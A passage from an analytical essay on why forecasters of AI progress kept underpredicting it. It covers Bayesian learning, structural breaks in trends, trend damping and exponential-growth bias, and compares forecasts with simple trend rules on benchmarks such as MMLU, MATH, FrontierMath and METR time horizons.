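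These errors are all positive, even though the forecaster has used the evidence perfectly. The prior made a true rate of 0 just as likely as a rate of 2, and with a rate of 0 the forecasts would have been too high by the same amounts. Noise can still reverse the sign in any one year. With a true rate of 2, the chance that the forecast is too low is 98% in the first year, 81% in the second, 73% in the third and 68% in the fourth.

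Learning can explain how a forecaster who reasons well underpredicts several years in a row, but it doesn't make such a run more likely. When growth beats the forecast in the first year, on average half of the surprise comes from a higher underlying rate and half from luck. The forecaster therefore raises their estimate of the rate by half the surprise, and as far as they can tell, the next error is as likely to be negative as positive. Before anyone knows the true rate, the chance of four underpredictions in a row is still one in 16.

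A forecaster who makes several forecasts at once can't learn between them, so one wrong guess about the rate can make them all too low. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 predicted scores for each of the next four years. In the example, someone who did that would expect totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings and be too low by 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The speed of learning depends on how sure the forecaster was to begin with. If s is the standard deviation of the prior and σ that of the noise, then after n years of data

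expected shortfall = initial shortfall/(1 + n × s²/σ²).

If s is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the shortfalls are 1, 0.8, 0.67 and 0.57, and the forecaster needs 12 years of data to reduce the shortfall to 0.25. They are still applying Bayes' rule correctly, but their prior assigned a probability of only about 1 in 30,000 to a rate of 2 or more, and a critic could reasonably ask what justified that confidence.

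### When the process changes

In that example the rate never changed. A structural break, meaning a lasting change in the process that generates the data, can cause a run of errors even if the forecaster knew the old rate exactly.

Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, argues that the usual theorems about the conditional mean, including that it is unbiased, don't hold when the distribution of outcomes shifts. The proofs assume that the forecaster averages over the distribution from which the outcome will come, but forecasters have to estimate that distribution from the past. If it has shifted since, they are averaging over the wrong one, and their errors will be systematic even though they did nothing irrational. Hendry compares this to the rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, which is true on a flat surface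 but not on a globe.

Hendry also distinguishes shifts from two more familiar kinds of surprise: an ordinary draw from a known distribution, like a roll of a die, and a rare extreme draw from a fat-tailed distribution. During the financial crisis, investment managers complained of several events in a row that were many standard deviations from the past average. A single shift in the average can easily produce a string of extremes in the same direction, while independent draws from a fat-tailed distribution seldom do. By the same reasoning, a run of upward surprises on AI benchmarks suggests a change in the pace of progress more than repeated bad luck.

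A forecaster who put the right odds on a break would still be unbiased across all possible histories, but Hendry points out that nobody knows those odds. There is no good way to forecast an unanticipated shift, which excuses the first miss but not the later ones, because forecasters can adjust once the shift has happened. Many economic models don't adjust, since they are built to return to a long-run average that may have moved. When applied to the recession that followed the crisis, the Bank of England's COMPASS model forecast rising growth while output was falling sharply.

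Adjusting quickly also has a drawback. Suppose growth runs at 1 doubling a year for nine years and then rises to 2, with the same noise as before. One forecaster predicts the average of all years so far, and another predicts last year's growth.

| Year after the break | Expected shortfall, average of all years | Expected shortfall, last year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0 |
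| Third | 0.82 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0 |

The second forecaster looks much better here. But if there had been no break, their expected squared error would have been 0.50, compared with 0.28 for the forecaster who used all the data. To choose well between the two methods, we would need to know how often breaks occur.

Professional forecasters have erred in one direction for about a decade at a time. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, found that US inflation forecasts from Federal Reserve staff and two surveys of private forecasters were all too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s. An influential earlier study had found no bias in the Fed's forecasts because the errors cancelled out over the whole period. Rossi and Sekhposyan instead ran the test on a moving window of years and looked at the window with the strongest evidence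 of bias.

They conclude that the forecasts weren't rational, but they blame the errors of the 1970s on oil shocks they call unpredictable. If nobody could have predicted the shocks, the first few misses are weak evidence that forecasters reasoned badly. The later misses are harder to excuse, since by then forecasters might have come to expect more shocks. The AI record since 2021 is only about half as long as one of these spells, so we can't tell whether its errors would also cancel out over a longer period.

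### Halfway between two trends

Todd had much the same problem in early 2025, when he often forecast halfway between the older trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024. We can write this as a weighted average of two hypotheses. Epoch AI estimated that the record on its combined index of benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. If w is the probability that the faster trend will last, the conditional mean is

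w × 15 + (1 − w) × 8.

With w at 50%, the forecast is 11.5 points, which will be 3.5 too low on average if the faster trend lasts.

Whether 50% was a sensible weight depends on the evidence for a faster trend, which was thin at first. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. It noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported that. The speed-up could also have been temporary. Developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and they might soon have run out of room to expand it.

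The weight should then have risen quickly. Suppose yearly gains vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points. After one year with a gain of 15 points, Bayes' rule raises w from 50% to 82%, and the shortfall drops from 3.5 points to 1.2. After a second such year, w is 96% and the shortfall is 0.3 points. The shortfall shrinks faster than in the first example because the forecaster only has to choose between two possible rates.

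Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that. If so, he learned about as fast as the arithmetic suggests he should have, but this is his own account and he has few scored forecasts.

Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026, when she raised her time-horizon forecast from a little under 20 hours to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. One estimate for 2025 had horizons doubling about every 135 days. At that rate, the record of five hours would have grown to about 39. On a logarithmic scale, her forecast was only about a third of the way from the slower trend to the faster one. That seems like little weight to give a trend with nearly two years of data, unless she had other reasons to expect a slowdown.

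A weighted average also can't be higher than the fastest trend in it, so no amount of evidence will move a mixture of 8 and 15 points above 15. If progress speeds up again, a forecaster who considered only those two trends will keep underpredicting, even after settling on the faster one. Todd also admits that he didn't put enough weight on further acceleration.

### Did progress really speed up?

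The evidence for a break in the trend in 2024 is fairly strong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's 50% time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and the WeirdML coding benchmark. The analysts fitted each curve to the results available at a given date and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, which is close to what a forecaster has to do.

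Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Overall, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but a break would have been hard to detect because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

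In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress on its index at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already about 4.7 points above the old one, or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. A forecaster could easily have mistaken the whole change for a one-off jump and expected the old pace to resume.

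Even the date of the break is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. The measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models directly. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, and progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

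After the break, Epoch AI's index rose in a straight line. The record set in June 2026 was 162.5, when the trend line was at 162.0. So anyone who had learned the new rate by 2025 should have stopped underpredicting, at least on this measure.

Two assessments that METR published in November 2026 suggest that progress sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that was already mostly on the faster trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

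The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and thought the data fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

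The other assessment concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of its models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict a fixed sample of text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

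gw (2026) gives a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Spread evenly, the whole fall since early 2024 comes to only about 0.06 a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because most of the gains in between came from later stages of training. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

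A sharp break in loss therefore needn't produce an equally sharp break in benchmark scores, and so far it doesn't seem to have done so. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend while two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, have not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

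Nobody forecasting from outside the companies in 2025 could have used either assessment. If there was a second break, it began after most of those forecasts were made, and the best evidence for it was inside the companies.

### Revisions that all go one way

A forecaster who is learning about a faster trend will probably revise upwards several times in a row. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this is a sign of poor reasoning. In a post that Lewis quotes, he says a good reasoner spends life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" towards views the good reasoner reached six years earlier. He thinks a good reasoner's own beliefs should move in unpredictable directions, because any predictable change is one they should already have made.

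Lewis replies that only the average revision has to be zero. In one of his examples, someone who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president in 2022 should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron, because that would happen in most of the futures they thought likely. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, the average forecast is still 60%, but the forecast will usually go up.

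The same can happen with AI trends. In the example with two trends, a forecaster who is 80% confident in the faster one has about a 69% chance of revising upwards after the next year's results. But even complete certainty would only raise their forecast from 13.6 points to 15, so Lewis's argument can justify a series of small upward revisions, but not large ones.

Forecasts of dates can also drift because the range of possible dates is lopsided. If AI will most likely reach some milestone soon but might take decades, the average expected date is later than the most likely one. As evidence comes in, the average will usually move a little earlier and occasionally much later. This partly defends the *AI 2027* team, who moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. The defence is only partial because they report medians rather than averages, and because their third move was much larger than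 their second.

Lewis also warns against being too impressed by forecasters who seem to be ahead of the crowd. Suppose the crowd correctly gives ten events a 90% chance each, and one forecaster gives each of them 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves towards the bolder forecaster, who looks prescient. But the bolder forecaster has a worse Brier score than the crowd, 0.098 compared with 0.090, because of the one event that didn't happen.

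Lewis is right about any single question. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair when forecasts on many unrelated questions are revised upward on average, because the forecaster could have raised them all at the start. But most AI questions depend on the same overall pace of progress, so they aren't unrelated.

### How fast should the shortfalls shrink?

If forecasters are learning, their shortfalls should shrink, and we can calculate how fast if we know how uncertain they were at the start about the rate of progress and how much progress varies from year to year. If their shortfalls stay at 0.8 or 0.9 doublings when the calculation gives 0.33 and 0.25, they are learning too slowly by their own standards.

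It would take a lot of data to be confident of this. In the first example, a single year's error has a standard deviation of about 0.55 doublings by the fourth year. That is as large as the difference between a shortfall of 0.25 and one of 0.8, so we can't reliably tell a good learner from a stubborn one by following one measure for four years.

The little evidence available is mixed. On MMLU, the Hypermind forecasters' shortfall grew from 10.4 points in the first year to 13.9 in the second, and roughly doubled in log-odds. If they were learning, it should have shrunk, although this is only one benchmark. Across the wider record, the mean error fell from 11.6 points in 2022 to 6.55 in 2025. That is a drop of less than half, while the shortfall in the first example would have fallen by three-quarters by the fourth year. But different people were forecasting different benchmarks, and the uncertainty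 in the 2025 figure alone could account for the gap between the two declines.

Forecasters also have to start learning again after each new break in the trend. If the pace changed in 2024, it is fairer to treat a forecast for 2025 as an early attempt to predict the new rate than as a fourth attempt to predict the old one. But someone could then blame every new miss on another break, so we should accept a break as an excuse only if measures other than the missed forecasts show it.

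Forecasters might also have been expected to see further breaks coming. Suppose that at the end of 2025 someone had seen one change of pace in three years, and it was upward. A crude but standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record. It gives a 2/5 chance of another change next year and a 2/3 chance that any change will be upward. If a change either doubles or halves a pace of 14 points a year, the conditional mean is

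0.27 × 28 + 0.13 × 7 + 0.60 × 14 = 16.8 points.

Someone who extended the new trend would forecast 14, which would be exactly right in most years but 2.8 points too low on average. Even if upward and downward changes were equally likely, the mean would be 15.4, because doubling adds more than halving subtracts.

Forecasters also had a specific reason to expect acceleration, since AI might speed up AI research. METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, though it thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. The *AI 2027* scenario already included this kind of feedback, so the feedback was hardly unanticipated in Hendry's sense.

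On the other hand, two years of straight-line progress on Epoch AI's index gave forecasters some reason not to allow for further acceleration. In Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, several curves that bend steadily upwards did about as well on individual measures as a single break in 2024. If the pace was rising all along, forecasters who extended straight lines left out an acceleration they could have tried to estimate. If the pace changed only once, they had just one surprise to learn from, and the shortfalls should have mostly disappeared within a year or two.

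## Did forecasters misjudge evidence that they had?

A forecaster who has noticed a faster trend can still extend it too cautiously. Psychologists call this trend damping. People shown a rising series of numbers tend to forecast a slower rise than the past trend, so their forecasts are too low whenever the trend continues.

In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested three explanations for why people forecast less change than a trend implies. The first is anchoring, in which people start from the last data point and add too little for the trend. The second is that the effect is an artefact of experiments, which usually show each person many series, so that forecasts drift towards the average slope. The third is that people have adapted to a world where growth tends to slow down, as it does for animal populations, tumours and new technologies.

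### Three experiments on trends

In Harvey and Reimers's first experiment, 662 participants, not counting those excluded for extreme answers, each saw 20 graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and forecast the next eight. Participants forecast too little growth on most of the steepening curves but too much on curves that were flattening out. Anchoring can't explain the overestimates, because someone who adds too little to the last point will forecast below the trend. Participants also gave lower forecasts for the same curve when the other curves they saw were flatter, as we would expect if damping were an artefact of the experiment.

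The second experiment used straight lines, and participants were paid, with bonuses for accuracy. Some of the 243 people in the analysis saw a shallow set of lines and others saw a steep set. The table shows the results for the less noisy graphs, in pixels per period.

| True slope | Forecast slope, shallow set | Forecast slope, steep set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | – |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | – |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | – |
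| 3.0 | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.68 |
| 4.6 | – | 4.15 |
| 5.4 | – | 4.95 |
| 6.2 | – | 5.42 |

In the shallow set, the forecast slopes averaged 2.22 and the true slopes 2.2. People underestimated the steepest slopes and overestimated the flattest, but these errors nearly cancelled out. Forecasters who are unsure of each slope and sensibly lean towards the average would do the same. In the steep set, however, the forecasts averaged 4.25 and the true slopes 4.6, a shortfall of about 8%. These participants may also have been leaning towards a gentler slope they expected from experience outside the experiment. If AI benchmarks are like the steep set, the same habit would make forecasts of them too low on average.

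In the third experiment, each person saw only one series, so other series couldn't influence the forecast. The 965 people in the analysis still damped straight and steepening trends, which means damping isn't just an artefact of seeing several series. They again forecast too much growth on flattening trends. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have adapted to the trends typical of their environment.

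But the result for flattening trends depended on which extreme answers they excluded, and it wasn't statistically significant when they included every participant. Without that result, anchoring could explain the damping in the third experiment, and a pull towards the average slope could explain the overshooting in the other two. Adaptation is plausible, but the experiments support it less firmly than the conclusion suggests.

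Harvey and Reimers also cite a 1983 study by Keren, in which people in Israel and Canada forecast food prices from figures that rose exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped the trend much less. By the same logic, people who have watched AI for years should damp its trends less than specialists in geopolitics. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament did expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, but they also knew more about AI, so this is weak support for the idea.

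### When damping is a good idea

The trends in these experiments continued, so damping them was a mistake, but real trends often don't continue. Harvey and Reimers describe a 1985 comparison by Gardner and McKenzie, who applied two versions of a standard statistical method to 1,001 real series. The version that damped trends did better at longer horizons, and a later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed this. Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that forecasters should damp more when the data are noisy or the trend is erratic.

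Damping is therefore a good default for someone who knows nothing about a series except its past values. Critics who call it a fault in AI forecasters have to show that the forecasters had reason to expect AI trends to last longer than most. That case is stronger for revenue and time horizons, which have no fixed ceiling, than for benchmark scores, which have to flatten as they approach 100%. Respondents to the 2025 survey seem to have expected the opposite, since they forecast too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the ceiling was close, and far too low on revenue.

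### Underestimating exponential growth

People have particular trouble with quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. If the growth continues, the index will reach about 22,000 after five more years.

In a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria, most people extended such series as though the growth rate in the exponent were about a fifth of its true value. When they saw graphs instead of numbers, the figure was only about 4%. Using a fifth of the true rate would give a forecast of about 400 for the index, and using 4% would give about 180. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

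More data can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve. Students who saw seven points gave forecasts about a third as high as those from students who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring points, which are smaller when the points are closer together.

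The error also appears outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households more prone to it borrow more and save less, even after allowing for many other differences between them.

AI experts probably don't make the error to anything like the same degree. Wagenaar and Timmers gave students 20 seconds a problem, whereas an expert can plot the data and use a calculator. Cordes, Foltice and Langer point out in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a calculator won't help someone who hasn't realised that growth compounds. But the format of the data can help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated epidemics most when the graph had an ordinary scale, and were more accurate when it had a logarithmic one.

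People also forecast exponential growth better when they are given its doubling time. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which some people were told that an infection was growing by 26% a day. Their median forecast was 15,000 cases, when the right answer was about a million. Others were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median forecast was 256,000. METR reports its time-horizon trend as a doubling time, so forecasters get it in the more helpful form.

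LEAP's experts used far more of the growth rate than the students, who used 20% of it. The experts' median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 implied growth at 97% of the long-run rate, or 63% of the faster rate seen in 2025. They seem to have understood compounding well enough but given little weight to the faster recent trend.

Exponential growth is less obvious in percentage scores, because the scale ends at 100. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, someone who expects equal steps in points will forecast 10% after three more steps, while someone who expects each step to double the score will forecast 32%. Doubling is a reasonable approximation only while scores are low. Todd's admission that he misread progress on a logarithmic curve is the most direct evidence that an informed forecaster overlooked exponential growth. However, he is one person explaining his errors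 afterwards, and he also calls his forecasts for LEAP "rushed".

### The reasons forecasters gave

Some mistakes can be identified without knowing the outcome. In 2022, the Hypermind forecasters' median prediction for the next MMLU record was lower than the score Steinhardt had already argued existing methods should reach. Unless they had a good reply to that argument, they used the evidence poorly, and this would be true even if the record had not risen afterward.

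The written explanations in the 2025 survey contain a similar mistake. OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if a model either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued, probably correctly, against the first possibility but didn't expect the second, which alone was enough to raise the rating.

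The survey's benchmark forecasts fell furthest short on Cybench. Epoch AI's analyst thought one of the two main reasons was that respondents hadn't extrapolated existing trends. Respondents wrote that the tasks would be hard for AI but didn't explain how they got from that to a number. This looks like a failure to use available evidence, though on SWE-bench Verified, the respondents who did cite a trend made forecasts that were too high.

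The RE-Bench explanations were also uneven. People who forecast below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their forecast a naive guess. People with mid-range forecasts relied more on past rates of improvement, but they extrapolated differently and got different answers.

These explanations are limited evidence about what caused the errors. Only a few dozen of the 421 respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and the analyst read the explanations already knowing which forecasts had been too low. A better test would be to sort the explanations by forecasting method before the outcomes are known, then check whether people who extrapolated were more accurate across all the benchmarks.

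Some of the shortfall came from outdated starting figures rather than from errors in respondents' reasoning. Revenue is the clearest example. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated starting figure, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been $21.8 billion, which would have removed about 40% of the shortfall. The reduction would be smaller if respondents had noticed that the starting figure was old and allowed for the extra months.

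### Language models that predict late

Language models also tend to predict that scientific advances will come later than they do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, including 2,755 about when an advance would appear. For advances published after its training data ended, each model's predicted dates were too late on average, by between 4.9 months for LLaMA 3.3 and 35.9 months for GPT-4o.

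However, every date question was about an advance that had already happened, and that alone would make even the best possible forecasts look too late. Suppose 100 advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The best forecast for each is five years. About 20 will arrive in the first two years, after one year on average, so the forecasts for them will be four years too late on average. The other 80 will arrive after six years on average, so the forecasts for them will be one year too early on average. The errors balance across all 100, but a researcher who collects the advances that have happened after two years will see only forecasts that were too late.

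Sampling probably isn't the whole explanation. Four of the models could also be tested on advances from before their training data ended, and their date scores were lower on those. An optimal forecaster who knew about an advance that had already appeared would give the right date. The models may not have known about these advances, or the questions may have misled them by asking when something "will be" developed. The models' answers also clustered on a few dates, which suggests a habitual response more than a considered forecast.

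Wu and colleagues report that always guessing the average date of the later advances beats every model. But nobody could have done this in advance, because it requires knowing when those advances appeared.

A fairer test has to include events that didn't happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three language models on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, some of which had resolved Yes and others No. Each model overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The questions cover politics and economics as well as technology, and a Yes doesn't always mean progress. The result therefore doesn't contradict the late dates, but it is evidence against the idea that language models generally expect too little to happen.

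Wu and colleagues also asked some questions about the future. In April 2026, when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the computer-use benchmark, was 79.6%, they asked when it would reach 83%. It did in May, earlier than every model had predicted. They asked before the advance happened, so they could not have chosen the question with hindsight. But this is only one question, and a question like this can be settled within weeks only if the advance comes early.

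The agreement between models adds less evidence than it seems to. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. If the errors of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested were equally correlated, the six would provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 models with independent errors.

### Would a simple rule have done better?

Forecasters probably used their data badly if a simple rule beats them with the same data. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better than a rule that extended current trends, but that comparison covered every subject from AI to renewable energy. For AI alone, we can test simple rules on the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023, treating the contest's first period as a full year.

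| Benchmark | No change | Same gain in points | Same gain in log-odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 91.0% | 84.6% | 86.4% |

On MMLU, extending the log-odds trend would have been off by less than two points, while the Hypermind forecasters were off by 14. On MATH, the same rule would have been 24 points too high, worse than predicting no change. Steinhardt's median was only slightly too high, so careful judgement was clearly more accurate than the rule there.

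Extending the MATH trend to 2024, the date in the tournament's question, would have given a forecast above 99%. The domain experts' median was 80%, and the outcome was probably in the high 80s. The experts forecast too low, but came closer than either the trend rule or the no-change rule.

The forecasters in the 2025 survey easily beat the no-change rule. Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts had a mean squared error of 152, compared with about 1,670 for the rule.

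Trend rules have done well so far in 2026. FrontierMath's record rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, and an equal rise in log-odds in 2026 would take it to 96% by the end of the year. It had reached 94% by September. For the time horizon, extending the 2025 pace gives about 39 hours, which is close to METR's November results and well above Cotra's forecast of 24 hours.

But these successes depend on choosing the right version of the rule. Extending FrontierMath's 2025 gain in points gives 79%, and extending the older time-horizon trend gives less than 20 hours. A critic who can choose the scale, the starting date and the benchmark after seeing the results will nearly always find a rule that would have worked.

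### Finding the winner afterwards

The same problem arises with people. Suppose all 421 respondents to the 2025 survey had guessed the Cybench score at random, with guesses normally distributed around 62% and a standard deviation of 15 points. About 18 of them would have been within two points of the actual score of 82%. Any of those guesses could look like proof that the evidence had been available to everyone.

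A forecaster's success is better evidence if we picked them out before the result. Steinhardt published his 2022 distributions in advance, so his success is more impressive than Eric Schmidt's correct prediction about mathematics, which Todd singled out after it had come true. Cotra's record is a small test of whether such success lasts. She came third in the 2025 survey, but her next published forecast, for the time horizon, was somewhat too low.

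A forecaster who keeps beating the others may have more information, like the participant who heard GPT-4's MMLU result early, so even lasting success doesn't prove that the others reasoned badly. Showing that they misjudged their evidence requires a forecaster or rule that keeps doing better on new questions without extra information.

### Correcting the forecasts in advance

If forecasters have a stable habit of expecting too little progress, we should be able to measure it in one contest and correct for it in the next. In the first year of the Hypermind contest, forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by 5.8 points, and it rose by 43.4. They expected the MMLU record to rise by 13.1 points, and it rose by 23.5. The combined gain was 3.54 times the forecast, while the gain on MMLU alone was 1.79 times the forecast.

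The table below applies these ratios to the gains forecast in the 2025 survey, capping scores at 100%. It also shows each forecast with the Hypermind forecasters' mean error added.

| Correction to the 2025 forecasts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 152 |
| Multiply gains by 3.54 | 1,239 |
| Multiply gains by 1.79 | 370 |
| Add 11.6 points (mean error on all four 2021 benchmarks) | 135 |
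| Add 3.0 points (mean error without MATH) | 122 |

Multiplying by 3.54 would have produced a forecast of 100% on every benchmark, including FrontierMath, where the outcome was 40.7%. In log-odds, the ratio is about 3.0 and the mean squared error is still above 1,100. Even the best multiplier in hindsight, 1.17, lowers the error only to 119, and any multiplier above 1.34 makes the forecasts worse.

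The 2021 forecasts fell furthest short on MATH and MMLU, so the ratios probably overstate how much forecasters usually underpredict. The 2025 respondents were also different people, and they already expected large gains, averaging 33 points. A correction based on forecasts of 6- or 13-point gains was unlikely to suit them.

The correction would have worked better on the Hypermind forecasters' own predictions. In July 2022, they expected the MMLU record to rise by 5 points in the next year. Multiplying that gain by 3.54 gives a forecast of 85.2%, only 1.2 points below the outcome. Anyone could have made this correction at the time, because the first year's results were already out, but one benchmark is not enough to rule out luck.

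Adding points improved the 2025 forecasts, but this is a weak test. Those forecasts were 6.55 points too low on average, so adding any amount less than 13.1 points would have reduced the squared error. The improvement therefore shows only that forecasts were too low on average in both surveys, and the 2025 shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.
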